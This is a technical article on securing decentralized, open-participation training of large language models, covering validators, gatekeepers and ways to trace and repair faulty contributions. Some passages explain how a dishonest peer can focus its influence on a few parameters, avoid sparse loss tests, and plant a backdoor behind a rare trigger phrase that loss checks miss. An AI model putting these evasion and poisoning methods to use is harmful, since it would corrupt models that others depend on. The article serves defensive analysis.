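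A faulty peer can still concentrate its influence on a few parameters. Suppose 14 honest contributions spread their length evenly over d parameters and agree on every direction. Ignoring compression, each adds 1/√d to each entry, for a total of 14/√d. A faulty peer that puts all its length into K entries adds 1/√K to each, which is larger if

K < d / 196

The peer can therefore reverse the direction of the update for about 0.5 per cent of the parameters, or six million in a model with 1.2 billion. Each parameter moves only a little per round, but the peer can push the same ones again in the next round if it keeps its place.

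A misbehaving peer may keep its place for some time, because the validator had time to run the loss test on only five peers per round. At least ten of the 15 contributions in the average could therefore be included without a loss test. If the validator chose five of 25 peers at random each round, a peer that misbehaved in ten rounds out of 100 would face a loss test in only two of those ten on average. It would earn tokens for its honest work in the other 90 rounds. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious peers may escape detection, and that a peer can do damage before its score falls.

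### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

In the 2025 run, Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and peers could alter the training program to improve their scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size in the ordinary way with 15 workers. The two models had nearly equal accuracy on three standard tests. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, while the open run's model and the ordinary one scored 71.4 and 71.9 per cent on PIQA, and 59.2 and 58.9 per cent on ARC-Easy.

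The open run may have used more data to reach this result. The ordinary run used 120 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers could only estimate the open run's total, at between 100 and 200 billion, because they did not control how much each peer processed. During the first half, the open run's loss fell faster than the ordinary run's, which suggests that payment encouraged peers to process more than the default 400,000 tokens per round.

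The researchers also simulated three peers to test the ratings. One trained normally, one used twice as much data, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The ratings quickly separated them. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can detect extra effort and one common accident, but none of the three peers was trying to deceive the validator. The researchers say that giving contributions equal length greatly reduced the effect of faulty peers in practice, but they report no measurements.

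### Covenant-72B

The same team, now called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for Covenant-72B, a model 60 times as large. Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026 that peers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Peers trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging contributions, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time.

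The new run scaled contributions relative to their median length instead of reducing the average to signs. This prevented an abnormally long contribution from dominating. For example, if five contributions have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, the median is 1.1, and the longest is scaled down to 1.1. Like Gauntlet's earlier method, this limits a contribution's size but not its direction.

Compression makes some other robust rules hard to use. Each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 values and kept the rest for later rounds. Taking the median for each parameter would give zero wherever fewer than half the peers had sent a value. The model would barely learn unless the peers mostly chose the same parameters.

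The run kept more peers active than it needed so that another could quickly replace any peer that left. On average, 24.4 peers submitted contributions in each round and the validator accepted 16.9, with a maximum of 20. Participation was still lower than planned at one stage, so the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run.

At least 70 registered identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower limit on the number of participants, because registrations can change hands. But one operator can hold several registrations, so there could be fewer than 70 independent operators. An attacker would need ten accepted peers to take half of the 20 places, which means 80 B200 processors at the minimum specification. That is expensive for an individual but not for a large company or a government.

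The next table gives some of the benchmark results as percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who trained it | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
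| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One organisation | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matched conventionally trained models of similar size on some tests and fell a little behind on others. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a modest standard. The models also differ in data, size and training method, so the table cannot show how open participation affected quality.

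### Runs with an admission list

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience also trained over the internet, but only with participants the organisers had approved. According to Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 used a version of DiLoCo on up to 14 machines with eight processors each. Machines could join and leave during training. With 14 approved participants, f has a clear meaning again, because one faulty machine is 7 per cent of the network and its owner cannot come back under a new name without the organisers' approval. But approval does not stop a participant's hardware from failing or an intruder from taking it over.

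A network can use an admission list to decide centrally who takes part, even if it has no central server for gradients. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* explains that Psyche uses a program on the Solana blockchain to coordinate training, while peers send gradients directly to one another. Nous Research trained its Hermes 4.3 model on Psyche and reports that it did better on a range of tests than a version trained conventionally.

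### Pluralis's gatekeeper

Pluralis Research ran an open network in which no participant held the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The system split the model into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines, and contributors could join the five in between. 176 operators supplied 330 machines, so counting machines would overstate the number of independent parties by almost a factor of two.

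Anyone could apply, but a single service called the Authorizer decided whom to admit. It checked each machine's hardware and connection, whether other machines could reach it, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. It also chose which stage each machine would join, so attackers could not choose to gather at one stage. Admitted machines received a signed credential, which they showed to one another before exchanging data. Credentials soon expired, so the operator could remove a machine by not renewing its credential. But if the Authorizer failed for long enough, honest machines would lose access too.

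Demand far exceeded the 60 places available to contributors at any one time. The Authorizer received 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and rejected 99.98 per cent of the requests, mostly because the network was full. Only 208 of the addresses gained entry. With so little room, an attacker could shut out honest contributors by occupying some of the places.

Avraham and colleagues relied more on screening contributors at entry than on checking their results. Machines at the same stage averaged a rotating 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages, so a contributor that disconnected could not spoil the calculation. But these were ordinary averages, weighted by the number of examples each machine reported. One admitted contributor could therefore move them without limit by sending extreme values, and could increase its weight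 by overstating its count. The services that Avraham and colleagues list do not include verifiers like those in SENTINEL, the Pluralis system that Dolatabadi and colleagues designed for split models.

As another safeguard, the software on contributors' machines shut itself down if it found invalid gradient values or failed in two of its last three rounds of averaging. This helps against accidents, but an attacker who altered the software could remove the rule. The check for unmodified software is therefore crucial, but it is hard to make reliable when the attacker owns the machine and controls what it reports.

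The evidence on crashes is much better. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system processed tokens 63 per cent as efficiently as a comparison run in a data centre. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, and the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests, the researchers disconnected up to five contributors at one stage during averaging, with no noticeable effect on the others. They also repeatedly interrupted averaging while training a model with 1 billion parameters. Learning slowed when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed each round, and picked up again once the failing machines were gone. This threshold is approximate because it comes from a single run with several kinds of failure in succession.

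Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a later run in September 2026, which trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens to test a new design. In this design, machines send activations directly to one another, whereas Pluralis-8B, like SWARM, passed them through trainers. Trainers acted as the verifiers when SENTINEL was tested on SWARM. Without trainers on the route, such a network loses a convenient place to check messages and would need to put its verifiers elsewhere.

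Another company has announced a much larger split model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early run with 100 billion parameters in 16 stages, using single processors in many locations, and claims about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. That speed does not indicate how the network would handle a dishonest participant.

### Success without known attackers

Nobody knows how many attackers took part in these runs. Covenant-72B's validator left out an average of 7.5 contributions per round, but the reasons could have been slow connections, software errors, attempts to copy other peers, or good work that ranked too low. If no one tried to damage the model, its success is not evidence that Gauntlet could have stopped an attack. A controlled test would add a known number of faulty peers, let them adapt to the scoring rules, and compare the final model with one from a clean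 run.

Attackers may also have had little reason to sabotage these runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest models from Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research used about 1,000 times less computation than centralised training. Covenant-72B is not among its examples. If many people come to depend on models from open networks, sabotage will become more worthwhile, and past runs may be a poor guide to how often it happens.

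A loss test is also a weak defence against backdoors. Suppose a peer trains on its assigned text but adds a few examples that teach the model a harmful response to a rare phrase. The phrase almost never appears in the assigned or random text sampled for the test, so the contribution still lowers the loss on both and passes. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, an early report on the Covenant-72B run, explains that the team judged how well the run was going by its loss, its benchmark results and comparisons with other models, all of which could look normal despite a backdoor.

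A test that uses the right trigger phrase can still miss a backdoor if it is run too early. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), one of 16 peers tried to plant a backdoor in an existing language model. For twelve rounds, the backdoor worked about as rarely as in a run without an attacker, and then its success rate rose sharply. When a model is split into stages, an attacker may not need to control all of it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a single middle stage, the only kind of stage open to contributors in Pluralis-8B.

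### The hubs that remained

In the 2025 Covenant-72B run, each peer downloaded the selected contributions and averaged them itself, without a central server. The validator with the largest stake chose the contributions and published the list, along with the location of saved models. Bittensor used a weighted median of several validators' scores to determine payments, but this did not check the list. A fault in the validator with the largest stake could therefore change the model even if all the others were honest.

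Both runs also used cloud storage. For Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its contributions to its own area of Cloudflare's R2 service, and the others downloaded them from there. This avoided the difficulty of connecting home and office networks directly and gave every upload a reliable timestamp. The drawback, according to the 2025 paper, is that the network can be no more reliable than the storage provider. Adding peers does not reduce this risk, because they all depend on the same company.

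Covenant-72B's training also depended on Bittensor, which supplied the registrations and payments. On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the report on Covenant-72B appeared, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets and shut down their infrastructure without anyone else's agreement. Steeves, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet, did not address the accusations in his first public responses.

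The allegations remain one side's account, but the TAO token fell immediately in response, from $338 to $285 within two hours, before recovering slightly to $294. At that price, a peer earning the same number of tokens as before was paid about 13 per cent less for the same work. If Dare's account is right, one person could also stop the payments altogether, which would remove the main reason for strangers to contribute honest updates.

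## Can a fault be traced and its effects removed?

After a flawed update has entered a model, the operator has to notice it, find and exclude its source, and repair the model. Each step requires information the operator may not have, such as when the fault began or which participants' data looks unusual even without a fault.

### Finding the source

A serious fault can cause only a small loss of accuracy. In *FedDebug*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) trained an image classifier with ten participants, one of which had mislabelled data. When 60 per cent of that participant's labels were wrong, the shared model's accuracy fell from 73.8 to 71.1 per cent. When nearly all of them were wrong, it fell to 57 per cent. A fault may also become noticeable only several rounds after it enters.

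FedDebug records every participant's model and reported results in each round. A developer can step back through earlier rounds in a simulation while the real training continues. Recording made aggregation about 48 per cent slower but lengthened each round by only about 1.2 per cent, because training takes most of the time.

The server has no access to participants' private data, so FedDebug tests their models on images it generates itself:

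- It generates random images and keeps up to ten on which at least five models predict the same label. Each image must produce agreement among a different set of participants.
- It runs every model on each image and records which neurons, the network's small computing units, give an output above 0.003.
- It leaves out one participant at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
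- It identifies as faulty the participant whose absence leaves the most active neurons in common.

Suppose three models activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, while a fourth activates 1, 4 and 5. When FedDebug leaves out the fourth model, the remaining three have three active neurons in common. When it leaves out any one of the others, the remaining three share only neuron 1, so it identifies the fourth participant as faulty.

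When one of 10, 30 or 50 participants was faulty, FedDebug identified it on every test image in all 36 settings. The search took about 2.1 per cent as long as a round of training. To find several faulty participants, FedDebug removes the one it has identified and repeats the search. When two to seven participants were faulty, its average accuracy was 90.3 per cent, but it was only 50 to 80 per cent for one type of network with 50 participants.

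These tests were easier than many real cases. In the main tests, all of the faulty participant's labels were wrong. When only 40 per cent of them were wrong, FedDebug's accuracy fell to about 58 per cent with one type of network and 87.5 per cent with another. The tests with "uneven" data varied how much data each participant had but not which classes it contained, so they show little about honest participants with rare data. The search also always identifies one participant as faulty, even if all are honest, by choosing the one whose model differs most from the others.

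*FLDetector* (2022) looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent over time. A gradient depends on the current model, so when the model changes slightly, an honest participant's gradient should change by a predictable amount:

predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H (θ(t) − θ(t−1))

Here gᵢ(t) is participant i's gradient in round t, and H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the gradient varies as each parameter changes. The server estimates H from recent rounds and flags participants whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Like SENTINEL's violation counters, this avoids judging a participant on a single unusual message.

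FLDetector uses the same H for every participant, so its estimates can be wrong when participants have different data. If two honest participants have the losses (θ − 1)² and 2(θ − 1)², moving the model by 0.1 changes their gradients by 0.2 and 0.4, and a shared estimate of 0.3 is wrong for both. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed when participants' data differed. Consistency is also weak evidence of good data, because a participant that trains correctly on the same wrong labels every round will send consistent updates.

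### Repeating the work

An operator that controls the training data can check the calculations directly. In DRACO, which Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, the server gives the same examples to several machines and compares their gradients. If up to f machines may be faulty, the server sends each batch to 2f + 1 machines. At least f + 1 of these return the correct gradient, so the majority is always right. The server recovers the exact correct gradient and identifies the machines that sent something else within one round.

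Tolerating one faulty machine this way triples the computation, and tolerating five multiplies it by 11. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) describes later schemes that reduce the burden on the machines. In one, the server detects errors and then does extra computation itself to locate them. Detection requires only f + 1 copies, because at least one must come from an honest machine and will differ from any wrong answer.

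Li and colleagues give up exact recovery to reduce computation further. In their method, each machine computes gradients on several overlapping batches and sends a weighted sum. Suppose four batches have gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In a simplified arrangement, four machines each average the gradients of two batches and send 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.05. The variance falls from 0.0125 to 0.005, so the guaranteed limit on a robust rule's squared error also falls by 60 per cent, although the machines do twice the computation. The server then applies a robust rule without identifying the faulty machines, but it must still be given the share of machines that may be faulty.

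Random audits take less computation because they repeat only some of the work. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022), randomly chosen participants recompute others' gradients from the same public data. If the results don't match, the other participants repeat the calculation and ban whoever was wrong, even if it was the accuser. This discourages false accusations.

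If an honest auditor has a 5 per cent chance of checking each update, a faulty participant sends 20 bad updates on average before an audit catches one. Misbehaving less often delays the ban but does not increase this average. Audits do not limit how much harm each update does, so Gorbunov and colleagues combine them with centred clipping. A ban also has little effect if the participant can return under a new name.

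Both approaches require other machines to have the same data, so they can't be used with private photos or hospital records. As with Verde, rounding differences between honest machines can complicate the comparison, and harmful examples in the shared data go undetected.

### An alarm without a culprit

Peers have less information than a server, and one option is to detect a fault without tracing its source. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024), in *VALID*, argue that attackers are absent most of the time, so a network should not sacrifice accuracy in every run to guard against them. VALID's nodes train with ordinary gossip and check the result afterwards. Each honest node then either accepts its model or declares that an adversary is present.

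The nodes first check that each node sent the same values to all its neighbours and computed each new model correctly from its own gradient and the messages it received. To do this, they exchange short hashes instead of sending the whole record again. They reveal the keys for the hashes only after everyone has committed to an answer, so a faulty node cannot construct a false record that matches the hashes.

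The nodes then check that the average of the final gradients is close to zero, as it is at the best shared model, and that their average squared length does not exceed δ, a known limit on how much honest participants differ. If either check fails, the node that detects the failure raises an alarm and its neighbours pass it on.

The second check can miss a faulty node whose false value is close to the honest ones. For the four honest participants with best values of 0.75, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.35, let each loss be half the squared distance from the participant's best value, and let δ be 0.06. If a faulty fifth node acts as if its best value were 100, the average squared gradient rises to about 1,567 and triggers an alarm. If it acts as if its best value were 1.40, the average squared gradient is just under 0.06, so the nodes accept a model of 1.12 instead of 1.05.

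Bakshi and colleagues call a model such as 1.12 admissible, because it would be the right answer if the faulty node really held such data. They prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker can steer the network to any admissible model without raising an alarm, whichever protocol of this type is used. A larger δ tolerates more diverse honest participants but also gives attackers more freedom to steer the network.

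VALID does not require an honest majority, but the honest nodes must remain connected and every loss function must have a single valley. The theory therefore excludes deep networks, although the researchers tested one on digits in a network of 20 nodes. They first ran VALID without an attacker and adjusted its sensitivity until it raised no false alarms. VALID then detected an attacker that added random noise to its model.

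An alarm does not identify the faulty node, and it comes only after training has finished. One participant can therefore waste an entire run by misbehaving openly. The suggested responses to an alarm are to switch to a slower robust method or to stop and find the adversary.

### Identifying faulty neighbours

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to identify faulty neighbours early enough to continue without them. The nodes first train with an existing robust method until their models are similar. Each node then splits a reserved part of its data into two random halves, computes a gradient from each, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. A neighbour's score depends on how its two gradients compare with the others.

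Two halves are more informative than one because their random errors are independent, while a lasting difference in the underlying data should appear in both. The method sets its threshold to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of honest neighbours among those it flags. With a limit of 10 per cent, at most one in ten flagged neighbours would be honest on average.

Each node stops using messages from the neighbours it flagged and continues with ordinary training, adjusted for links that now work in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network then converges about as fast as one without faults. The faulty nodes no longer influence training, so they don't cause the permanent error that remains under robust rules.

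The proof assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution and that each faulty node draws from a different one. It does not cover a node that behaves well during the check and attacks later, when the others no longer use a robust rule. Repeating the check would reduce this risk.

The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Identifies the source? | What it needs in advance |
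|---|---|---|
| FedDebug | Yes | Every participant's model, mostly honest participants, and a decision on how many to remove |
| FLDetector | Yes | Each participant's updates over several rounds, and fairly similar honest data |
| Coded redundancy such as DRACO | Yes | A limit on f, and data that several machines can use |
| Audits and bans | Yes, eventually | Data that auditors can use, and names that are hard to replace |
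| VALID | No | A limit on honest differences, and a connected honest subgraph |
| Statistical identification | Yes | Identically distributed honest data, a faulty minority and a connected honest subgraph |

### Why subtraction fails

Even when the operator knows who sent a flawed update, subtracting it from the model may not undo its effects, because later updates may have already corrected part of the error. In the toy training model, a single message of 100 raised the shared value by 19.79, from 1.05 to 20.84. The honest participants had pulled it back to 3.52 by round 4, so subtracting 19.79 at that point would overcorrect.

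Subtracting 19.79 at this point gives −16.27, which is much further from 1.05 than the damaged value was. The honest participants had computed their later updates from the damaged model, so those updates had already corrected most of the error, and subtracting the original error corrects it a second time.

In the toy model, each round halves the error, so an operator could subtract an eighth of 19.79 and get the right answer. In a deep network, each later update depends on the damaged model in a complicated way. With a median or another robust rule, the operator can't even assign each participant a separate share of the aggregate, because removing one update may change which of the others count.

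### Going back, or starting again

The operator can instead return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training without the source of the fault. This repairs the damage if the checkpoint predates the fault. Suppose a fault began in round 650, the operator noticed it in round 1,000, and the system saved a checkpoint every 100 rounds. Returning to round 600 removes the fault's effects but requires repeating 400 rounds of training. If the operator wrongly dates the fault to round 750 and returns to round 700, the model keeps the effects of 50 faulty rounds.

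FedDebug supports this kind of repair. It recombines the stored models from the first faulty round, leaving out the faulty participant's model, and restarts training from the result. Gill and colleagues measured how well FedDebug finds faulty participants, but not how good the repaired model is.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that the server may not know when an attack began, so it may have no checkpoint that it can trust. The safest solution is to retrain from the start without the malicious participants, but this makes phones and other small devices repeat all their work. FedRecover also starts with a new model, but the server estimates most of the honest updates from those it stored during the original run:

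estimated gᵢ(t) = stored gᵢ(t) + H (θ_new(t) − θ_old(t))

The formula adjusts each stored update for the difference between the damaged model and the new one. In the toy example, the participant whose best value is 0.75 sent 10.795 when the shared value was 20.84. Its training moves the shared value halfway to its best value, so H is ½. If the new shared value is 1.05, the estimate is 10.795 + ½(1.05 − 20.84) = 0.90, exactly what the participant would have sent.

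A real Hessian is too large to calculate or store, because it would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. The server instead uses L-BFGS, an approximation that estimates the matrix's effect from a few recent changes in the model and in the updates. Errors can accumulate, so the server requests real updates from participants in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

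With 1,000 rounds, for example, the server might request real updates in the first 20 rounds, the last five and every twentieth round between them. Participants would then compute updates in 73 rounds, plus any with abnormal estimates, instead of all 1,000.

In one test on images of digits, 40 malicious participants planted a backdoor that worked every time, despite trimmed-mean aggregation. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1 per cent and had an error rate of 7 per cent on ordinary images. FedRecover saved participants an average of 88 per cent of the work of retraining. Cao and colleagues report that it also matched retraining when the detection method missed some malicious participants or wrongly removed honest ones.

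There is also a proven bound on how far the recovered model can be from a retrained one. If each estimated update has an error of at most M and the loss is strongly convex with curvature of at least μ, the bound eventually falls to about 2M/μ for a small learning rate. The proof covers plain averaging and assumes the server has found every malicious participant.

The main drawback of keeping every participant's updates is storage. With 100 participants, 1,000 rounds and a million parameters at four bytes each, the stored updates take up 400 gigabytes, while one checkpoint takes up four megabytes. For 16 participants training a model with a billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, the updates would take up 640 terabytes, even at two bytes per parameter. The server must also see each participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

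| Repair | Storage | New work for participants | Damage that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without the source | None | Ordinary training | Any effect that later training does not correct, such as a backdoor |
| Return to a checkpoint | A few models | All rounds since the checkpoint | Anything that entered before the checkpoint |
| FedRecover | Every model and every update | About 12 per cent of a full run in the digit test | Estimation errors and the influence of undetected sources |
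| Retrain from the start | None | A full run | The influence of undetected sources |

Another approach is to plan for removal before training begins. Cao and colleagues describe a method from machine unlearning, the study of removing the influence of chosen data from a model. The method trains several separate models and combines their results, so a piece of bad data affects only one of them. If 100 participants train ten models in groups of ten and one participant is faulty, only one model needs retraining. But if ten randomly chosen participants are faulty, an average of 6.7 models will need retraining. Separation also limits what the groups can learn from one another during training.

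### Excluding honest participants

Most of these repairs begin by excluding a participant, which is harmful if the participant was honest. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods often mistake honest participants for malicious ones, especially when some attackers reduce general accuracy and others plant backdoors.

False accusations can outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 participants are faulty, and a detector flags all ten but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Banning everyone flagged would remove about 50 honest participants along with the ten faulty ones.

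The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. A hospital that treats a rare disease may activate different neurons from other hospitals, send less predictable gradients and look like a faulty neighbour in a statistical test. A robust rule may give its updates little weight in some rounds, but a ban excludes them from all future rounds. Retraining or FedRecover would remove its past contributions too. Average accuracy might barely change, because few test examples involve the disease.

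More evidence about the suspected fault can reduce these errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes a method that starts from an input the finished model misclassified and tries to identify the participants responsible. In the paper's tests, the full method was almost always right, but a simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged at least eight honest participants under every attack tested on CIFAR-10.

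Operators can also choose a response that suits the evidence. When a company finds a defective processor, it can remove the machine and give its data to another, so the model still learns from that data. When a hospital's updates look unusual, the operator could reduce their weight and ask the hospital to check its labels and software before deciding whether to ban it. The hospital could show that it calculated its updates correctly by letting an auditor repeat its training, but the auditor would have to see patients' records, and the audit would not establish whether the hospital's diagnoses were correct.
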